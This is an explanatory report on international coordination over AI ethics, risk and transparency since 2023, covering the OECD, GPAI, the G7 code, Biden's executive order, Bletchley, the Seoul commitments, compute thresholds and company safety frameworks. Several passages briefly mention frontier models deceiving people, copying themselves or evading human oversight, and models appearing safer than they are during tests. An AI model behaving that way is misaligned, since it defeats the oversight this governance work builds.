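# International coordination on AI ethics, risk and transparency since 2023: the forums and what they agreed

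## What existed before November 2023

Since November 2023, governments, AI companies and standards bodies have been trying to agree internationally on how organisations should use artificial intelligence on people, how they should manage its risks, and what its makers must disclose. They have met at summits, in treaty negotiations, in technical committees and at the United Nations. Several forums were already at work before the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which is usually treated as the starting point. Much of the vocabulary of the later agreements comes from those earlier forums. This report covers only civilian AI; states discuss military systems in other forums.

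### The three matters in one case

Suppose a bank buys an AI system that scores loan applications. The software company that built the system is its developer, and the bank, which uses it on customers, is its deployer. Rules often treat the two separately because the developer knows how it trained the system, while the bank knows whom it turns down.

If the bank refuses an applicant, deployment ethics concerns what it owes her: fair treatment, care with her personal data, a person who can review her case and a way to complain. Risk management should have started well before she applied. The bank and the developer ask how the system could go wrong (by scoring everyone from one district too low, for example), measure how often it does, reduce the problem and keep monitoring the system once it is running. Transparency obligations are duties to disclose. The bank may have to tell the applicant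 why it refused her, the developer may have to tell the bank where the system is unreliable, and a regulator may want records from both.

On 19 September 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2023), issued guidance that lenders using AI must give specific and accurate reasons when they refuse credit. A lender cannot simply tick a reason on the agency's sample form if the real reason was something else. The guidance explained legal requirements lenders already had. Much of the binding protection people had against automated decisions in 2023 came from older national laws on credit, employment or personal data that happened to cover AI as well.

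### What each kind of text can do

International agreements on AI take several legal forms, and the form largely decides whether the loan applicant would ever notice.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | What it changes for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Ministers or leaders at a meeting | Nothing directly. Its government has stated an aim and may legislate later. |
| Voluntary code | Companies, or governments that invite companies to sign | If the bank or the developer signs, critics can hold it to its word. No court can enforce the promise as such. |
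| Technical standard | Committees of national standards bodies | The bank can follow it and hire an auditor to certify that it does. A law or contract can make it compulsory. |
| Treaty | States | It binds the states that ratify it, and they must then act through their own law to reach the bank. |
| Regional law | In Europe, the EU's institutions | It can bind the bank and the developer directly, with regulators and fines behind it. |

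Some organisations have their own forms of agreement, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. In 2019 its members adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. According to the notes to that text, OECD Decisions bind every member that did not abstain, while Recommendations are not binding but carry an expectation that governments will do their best to follow them.

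Non-binding texts can still influence binding law. Legislators working on AI, for example, have copied a definition from a non-binding text into a binding one.

### Frontier models and training compute

The bank's scoring system does one job, whereas a general-purpose model can draft letters, write software and answer medical questions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Rules based on a particular use are hard to apply to general-purpose models, because the developer cannot foresee every use and the deployer cannot see inside the model.

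Lawmakers needed a way to decide which models to regulate, preferably before anyone knew what a given model could do. Several settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The American executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶.

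A rule of thumb gives the total for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the words and pieces of words it trains on. The 6 comes from counting the operations for one parameter and one token, as the appendix to *ScAn-Bench* (2026) does. Making a prediction (the forward pass) takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards (the backward pass) takes about twice as many, so four more.

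The European Commission (2025) works through several examples in its guidelines for model providers. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the calculation gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹², or about 7.5 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the EU figure of 10²⁵. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need around 111 billion parameters to reach that figure.

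For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula's result depends on which parameters are counted. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates the training compute of one such model, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but activates 13 billion at a time. Counting the active parameters over 17 trillion tokens gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold. Counting all of them would give about 4 × 10²⁵, which is thirty times as much and above the threshold.

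Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

There is more disagreement about what compute to count than about how to count it. For the largest models, the Commission wants the cumulative total, including compute used for fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and for generating private synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main run, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% when they wrote. They also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If so, a step that takes little compute can change a model considerably while barely raising the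 count under either method.

Compute is a practical basis for a threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud companies can check it, and a high threshold spares small firms. But it is an imperfect proxy for danger, and as training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability. The researcher Sara Hooker warned in 2024 that thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler think her criticism lacks nuance. They accept that compute becomes a less reliable proxy over time, but argue that it should serve as a first filter. In their view, exceeding the threshold should lead to notification and closer testing, and the test results should mostly determine which safeguards follow.

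### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's text was the first standard on AI that governments agreed among themselves. More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society prepared the ground in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the result on 22 May 2019. It contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI:

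- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- fairness, privacy and other human rights, along with the rule of law and democratic values
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Five recommendations to governments follow, on research, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and international co-operation.

Transparency is the principle that gives the loan applicant the most. In the current wording, she should know that she is dealing with an AI system and get enough information to challenge a decision that harms her. She should also get plain information about the data and factors behind the decision "where feasible and useful". Those qualifiers matter because the bank will mostly be the one judging what is feasible. The accountability principle covers risk management, which developers and deployers should apply systematically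 at every phase of a system's life.

The OECD has revised its Recommendation on AI twice. On 8 November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate content. The revision of 3 May 2024 addressed misuse and disinformation, and added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

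By December 2023, eight non-members, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had joined the 38 members in adhering to the Recommendation. In May 2024 the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the EU. A version of the principles reached more countries through the G20, whose members include China, India and Russia. Meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, in June 2019, the G20 (2019) digital ministers committed themselves to an approach guided by principles that they called non-binding and "drawn from" the OECD's. In the annexed G20 AI Principles (2019), governments "support" the five principles but only "take note of" the recommendations on what governments should do.

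Nobody inspects compliance with the OECD's AI principles, but national officials report their AI policies in a survey twice a year, and the OECD publishes the answers. Its five-year review (OECD, 2024) counted 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions and found that 41 adherents had a national AI strategy, up from only a few countries in 2017. The review presents this as implementation. The figures are good evidence that governments were active and shared a vocabulary, but much weaker evidence that practice changed, for example in how banks treated applicants, because the survey records policies and not their effects. Governments that reported problems mostly had trouble turning general principles into practical measures, and some asked the OECD to set up proper monitoring.

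The clearest sign of the OECD's influence is that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both adopted its updated definition of an AI system.

### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began in 2019 as a more ambitious plan by French President Emmanuel Macron and Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to build a global consensus on how countries should develop and regulate AI, according to Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge* (2024). The plan got weak support from the United States and little involvement from China.

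In the UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), fourteen countries and the EU promised to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and pilot projects, but took on no duty to regulate. Experts would work in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The partnership had a secretariat hosted by the OECD and centres of expertise in Montreal and Paris.

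The partnership's hosting agreement with the OECD was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed. According to a GPAI concept note (2024), the agreement was extended by six months, a working group met five times, and members had to choose between a secretariat outside the OECD and a merger with the OECD's own AI work. They chose the merger, which was expected to cut costs and duplication. The OECD (2024) announced it at a meeting in New Delhi on 3 July 2024, with 44 countries taking part. The six from outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) have equal standing with the rest, which they do not have in the OECD's ordinary committees. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block a new country from joining.

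OECD officials said at the time that the new structure should make it cheaper for developing countries to join and that Africa was a focus. Only two countries, Malta and Saudi Arabia, have joined since the merger. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 46 countries and the EU as members, and Senegal is still the only one from sub-Saharan Africa. New members must adhere to the OECD Recommendation and pay €20,000 a year.

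### Work under way on standards, a treaty and a law

Technical committees had started earlier still. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary standards for most industries, and their joint committee on AI, SC 42, first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Its voting members are national standards bodies. An early membership list (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) has 22 of them, including those of the United States, China, Russia and India. Neither the OECD nor GPAI included all four countries. Standards take time, however. In October 2020 the committee approved its plan for a standard on how organisations should manage AI, and three years later it had still not published the standard.

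The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had been working towards an AI treaty since 2019. Its preparatory committee finished a feasibility study in December 2020, which concluded that binding and non-binding instruments should "complement each other", in the words of a Council of Europe leaflet. In June 2022 member governments asked a new committee to write the binding part, and a consolidated draft appeared on 7 July 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Heads of government had already promised at their 2023 summit in Reykjavík to finish the treaty "as a priority", according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and EU member states were still negotiating over it in November 2023.

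### What was missing in 2023

This earlier work hardly addressed frontier models. The OECD Principles apply to all kinds of AI, which has kept them usable, but they set no threshold of capability or compute at which a developer should do more. None of GPAI's four original working groups dealt specifically with the most capable models. When the OECD surveyed governments in December 2023, one replied that more work might be needed to judge how well the Principles handle risks from frontier systems, and several said the Principles would not be enough without regulation.

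Before November 2023, the forums had no common way of testing AI models. A government worried about a new system had no partner institute to consult and could get access before release only if the developer agreed.

Binding duties were the rarest of all, since the OECD Recommendation, the G20 statement and the ethics recommendation that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021 were voluntary, and the treaty and the EU law existed only as drafts. Both drafts were European projects, while the two main sources of AI technology were the United States and China, according to Science|Business in 2024. Forums that included both countries, such as the G20 and SC 42, produced only texts that a government or company could ignore without penalty.

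## Autumn 2023: Hiroshima, Washington and Bletchley

Between 30 October and 2 November 2023, governments produced three sets of texts on the most capable AI models, a subject the older forums had hardly addressed. The G7 asked developers of these models to follow a voluntary code. President Joe Biden ordered American developers to report to his government. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU agreed on a declaration, and a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing.

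### The G7's code for developers

The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU taking part) had begun its "Hiroshima AI Process" at a summit in that city in May 2023. On 30 October, in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders welcomed two results, a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct. The eleven principles offer guidance to organisations that develop, deploy or use advanced AI, according to the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* builds on them with more detailed instructions for developers. It also has eleven points:

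| Point | What the G7 asks of developers | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify, test for and reduce risks before and after release | Risk |
| 2 | Watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release | Risk |
| 3 | Publish each system's capabilities, limits and appropriate uses | Disclosure |
| 4 | Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academics | Disclosure |
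| 5 | Adopt and disclose policies on governance, risk management and privacy | Risk and disclosure |
| 6 | Protect models against hackers, thieves and disloyal staff | Risk |
| 7 | Use watermarks or similar methods so that people can recognise AI-generated content | Disclosure |
| 8 | Give priority to research on reducing risks | Risk |
| 9 | Give priority to AI for problems such as climate change, health and education | Deployment |
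| 10 | Help to write technical standards, and use them | Risk and disclosure |
| 11 | Manage data quality to limit bias, and protect personal data and intellectual property | Deployment |

Point 1 is the most detailed. Developers should test a system at several stages, especially before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The G7 lists seven kinds of risk to look for, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias, disinformation, and a chain reaction that could harm a whole city. The list mixes everyday harms with extreme ones and does not rank them.

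The code sets no capability threshold. It prohibits developing or deploying systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but each developer decides what counts as substantial.

The G7 was more exact about disclosure. For every significant new release, a developer should publish a transparency report that deployers can understand, with details of its safety evaluations, red-teaming results, the system's important limitations and its effects on fairness and privacy. A bank planning to build a loan-scoring tool on a general-purpose model could therefore learn where the model is unreliable. The code offers much less to the loan applicant. Developers should try to reduce harmful bias, and the G7 encourages them to tell people "where possible and appropriate" that they are dealing with an AI system. The code's eleven points do not include giving applicants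 the reasons for a refusal, a human reviewer or a way to complain.

The code is not binding. The G7 asked companies to follow it while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and promised to propose ways of monitoring whether they did. On 1 December 2023 the G7's digital ministers endorsed a wider package that included the code, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. According to *Documents of Achievement*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the package's other main component is a set of principles for "all AI actors", so the package also covers deployers. The promised monitoring eventually became a voluntary reporting framework at the OECD.

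### Executive Order 14110 and its repeal

On the day the G7 leaders issued their statement, Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot create powers that Congress has not granted, so Biden imposed the order's duties on companies under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

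He told the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines such a model as one that is broadly trained, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological and other weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition includes models that have safeguards against these uses.

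Until Commerce worked out better technical conditions, the reporting duty depended on compute:

- more than 10²⁶ operations to train any model
- more than 10²³ operations to train a model mainly on biological sequence data
- a computing cluster with a fast internal network and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, whose owner had to report its location and total computing power

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10²⁶ operations, using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. A cluster at the third threshold could do that much computing in about eleven and a half days if it ran constantly at its theoretical maximum speed. Real training runs are much slower.

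Developers had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to share the results of red-team tests and explain what they had done to make the model safer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until then, companies had to share the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to influence events. Under these rules, companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

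The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September, it proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required companies to report quarterly and answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The rule was mainly preparation for the next generation of models. The public would have learned little from it, because the bureau would have kept the answers confidential.

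Biden's order also covered deployment and was much firmer with federal agencies than with banks. He told his budget office to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. These were to include, where appropriate, notice that AI is in use, checks for discrimination, and human consideration and remedies for people who receive an adverse decision. For private lending, he only encouraged the CFPB and the federal housing finance regulator to consider requiring the firms they supervise to check their lending models for bias.

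Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, ending its reporting duty after less than 15 months. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) listed it among 78 revoked measures. Trump also told two senior advisers to review all agency actions taken under those measures and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which revived part of the idea in a weaker, voluntary form. It invites companies to give the government a 30-day window to examine new models before they release them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds some of the order's tasks similar to those in Biden's, but notes an apparent shift in focus from AI safety to security, especially cybersecurity. It also warns that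 a voluntary scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

### Who came to Bletchley Park

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped to organise it, planned for about 100 people, split roughly between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. He said the number was limited because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the final number of attendees as around 150.

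The invitation to China caused the most argument in Britain. Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to cancel it. She wrote that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed at the summit, The Independent reported. She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, replied that nobody could address the risks of AI effectively without China, but he confirmed that China was invited to only parts of the summit, according to CADE's *UK defends decision to invite China to upcoming AI safety summit*.

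China attended and joined the declaration. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, judged afterwards that Sunak had survived the controversy. Truss's objection was less important than it seemed, because the declaration contains almost nothing that a government could clearly break. China was not among the governments in the more sensitive session on testing, and the statement from that session refers to working with governments that have "aligned interests".

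### What the declaration contains

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with AI already used in housing, employment, health and justice. The attending governments acknowledged that this AI poses significant risks, and affirmed that fairness, privacy, human oversight and transparency, among other issues, needed attention. They then said that frontier models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or because people fail to control them, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

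The Bletchley Declaration gave developers of unusually powerful AI systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing. It also encouraged "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about companies' plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. This request is weaker than the G7's, which covers test results as well as plans, and far weaker than Biden's order, which compelled companies to give results to the government.

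The governments set themselves an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and developing policies suited to their respective laws and circumstances, cooperating where appropriate. The declaration has no compute or capability threshold, no rule on when a developer should stop, and no body to check what anyone does. It also gives people harmed by an AI system no way to complain.

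That vagueness probably helped 28 countries as different as China, the United States, India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya agree within a day. The only promise with a date was to meet again in 2024, which they did in Seoul that May. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

### Testing before release and a scientific report

On the second day, a smaller group discussed government testing. It consisted of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US), the EU and mostly American companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

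The UK government's summary reports that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is more detailed and more cautious. In it, governments recognise their "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models built in their countries, before and after deployment. They plan to invest in their own testing capacity, work towards common methods and, when it is safe to do so, share results with other countries where a model will be used. The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models.

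The participants did not settle how early a company should give testers a model, how much access the testers should have, or what should happen if the model fails a test. A company could release a model against a government's advice without breaking the agreement.

Still, the session led to lasting cooperation on testing. Britain used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and companies there promised to let it test their models before deployment. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, ministers credit the institute with helping developers fix weaknesses before systems come into wide use, though this is the government's account of its own institute.

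The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a leading Canadian AI researcher, to chair it. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), he was to summarise existing research without recommending policy, with advice from a panel of government representatives. By January 2025 the project had produced the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), involving 100 experts and a panel from 30 countries, the UN and the EU.

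Participants at Bletchley also raised bolder ideas, but made no commitments on them and left them for later summits. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. One proposal was that governments might treat some models as dangerous until developers proved them safe, with "gates" to pass before deployment. Participants also suggested government testing early in a training run, limits on how often a model may fail, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. They debated whether openly available models were dangerous or helped safety research.

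### The dispute over frontier risks and present harms

Critics attacked the guest list and the agenda before the summit began. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023), published nine days beforehand, complained that the public could not find out who would attend, and that the summit "seems to have been hijacked by Big Tech players". In RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert views from a London defence and security institute, Stephanie Hare called civil society "noticeably absent". She said the summit lacked trade unions, human rights groups and children's organisations, as well as people who knew fields such as policing, health care and financial services, where AI was already causing some of the worst bias and discrimination.

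The complaint about secrecy was fair when Byline Times made it, but the government had published the names of the organisations by 31 October. Hare's word "absent" was too strong. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, all of which work on harms to people or their rights. Her point about who was missing is stronger, because research and advocacy institutes cannot fully stand in for unions or for people an automated system has turned down.

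Companies were well represented. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry and related organisations, half of them with headquarters in the United States. The agreed texts alone do not establish whether those companies shaped the agenda. Under those texts, the companies accepted only light obligations, but they also accepted a role for government testers, which the word "hijacked" leaves out.

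The objection about present harms applies more to the summit's programme of work than to its declaration, in which governments called fairness, privacy, bias and human oversight "critically important". Both parts of their agenda concern frontier risk, as does the research network they promised to support. For present harms, they mostly welcomed work in other forums. Participants also disagreed about priorities. According to the UK government's summary, some argued that AI's effects on society might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality, and many wanted governments to tackle present and future risks together. Britain and its partners announced a separate £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa, but it gave nobody a remedy against a harmful system.

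The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) justified the summit's focus on frontier AI by the speed of its development and the difficulty of predicting its risks. It also argued that frontier risk had no forum of its own, while other bodies were already working on bias, privacy and similar problems. The claim about frontier risk was largely correct for the older forums. The G7's code did cover weapons, hacking and self-replication, but China, India, Brazil and the African states at Bletchley were not G7 members.

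The second half was weaker, because the other forums' work on present harms was still either voluntary or in draft.

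## May 2024: the Seoul commitments by AI companies

The companies at Bletchley Park had agreed to support testing of their next models, but nobody had settled what should happen if a model failed. On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, held by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to decide in advance what level of risk it would treat as intolerable, to publish that decision, and to stop work on a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

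### The eight promises

The commitments have eight points, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents. In short, a company promises to:

1. Assess a model's risks over its whole life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close the model is.
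3. Say how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing how the model behaves or by protecting its weights from theft.
4. Say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in its ability to do all this.
6. Assign staff, responsibilities and enough resources to the work.
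7. Tell the public how it is carrying out the first six points, unless that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information, and share more detail with trusted bodies such as its home government.
8. Explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks and checking that it keeps to its policy, "if at all".

Each company had to set out its approach in a safety framework and publish it before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

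The fourth point goes further than the G7's code, which has no thresholds. The Seoul signatories still judge for themselves which risks are intolerable, but they must do so beforehand and in public. The commitments also let a company change its approach as the science develops, provided it publishes the change and its reasons. A company that involves no outsiders can satisfy the eighth point by saying so.

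The commitments cover only frontier models, so a bank's loan-scoring tool falls outside them.

### How a capability threshold works

Some companies had written safety frameworks before Seoul. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Most use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that should trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Someone has to test the model to check a capability threshold, whereas checking a compute threshold takes only arithmetic.

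Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons, for example. The developer starts with a threat model, which is a plausible path to catastrophe, such as a person with some scientific training using the AI to make a known pathogen. It then describes the abilities the AI would need for that path to work, designs tests for them, and decides which safeguards a positive result would require.

OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI then needs strong safeguards before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, even if it does not plan to release the model.

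Companies set these thresholds at different levels. A model that made it much easier for someone with little skill to build a known weapon would count as "Critical" under Microsoft's framework but only "High" under OpenAI's. The tests are also uncertain, because a model can look safer than it is if testers do not uncover everything it can do.

### Who signed, and who did not

Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. MLex (2025) reported that the British government added four more on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI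 from China.

That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that drew worldwide attention in early 2025, did not sign. In December 2024, however, it and 16 other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) found very similar to the industry's international efforts.

Governments signed separate texts, collected in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The same ten countries and the EU that had held the session on testing at Bletchley issued the leaders' Seoul Declaration. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and backed the G7's code, but said only that they "note" the companies' commitments. In an annex, they said they intended to build a network of AI safety institutes.

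On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement. They said a frontier model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. Common thresholds would have dealt with the main weakness of the companies' pledge, which is that each signatory can choose its own.

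China did not join the ministers' statement, according to the law firm Freshfields. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had joined the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list of signatories, although the EU signed. China's government had therefore not agreed to work on common thresholds, even though Zhipu, a Chinese company, had promised to set thresholds with input from its home government "as appropriate".

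### How far the companies kept their promises

The publication deadline was the easiest promise to check. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the 16 original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, summarises the tracker as showing that six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. "Fully met" overstates the tracker's findings, since the Midas Project considered the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies.

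The twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 all came from Seoul signatories. The other eight of the 20 signatories had no framework in the comparison. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published no such framework. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

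For its comparison, METR read each framework and recorded which of nine elements it contained. All twelve companies described safeguards for deployed models, some form of oversight and a way of updating the policy. The other six elements were less common:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
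| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing for a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

At the core of the Seoul pledge, companies commit to set a threshold and to be willing to halt both development and deployment. By METR's count, only six companies had put all three elements in writing: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR checked only whether each element was present, which is a low bar. Meta, for instance, promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable".

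A more demanding test concerns the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments cover red-teaming, information sharing, security of model weights, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, watermarking, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on major problems such as climate change. The Seoul signatories reaffirmed nearly the same list as current good practice, so evidence on the White House commitments is also relevant to theirs.

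Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if the researchers found enough evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

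Those zeros are hard to interpret. The companies had promised to protect their model weights, but not to describe publicly how they did so, and some have good reasons to keep their security practices private. Several mostly do not develop models, so the promise hardly fitted their business. High scores are also hard to interpret, because a company might have done the same things without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and require proof that the public can check, such as a report after six months on what the company did for each promise.

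The most recent scoring is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey of the companies. Five companies answered the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The index lists Zhipu under its newer name, Z.ai.

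| Company | Seoul signatory | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F |

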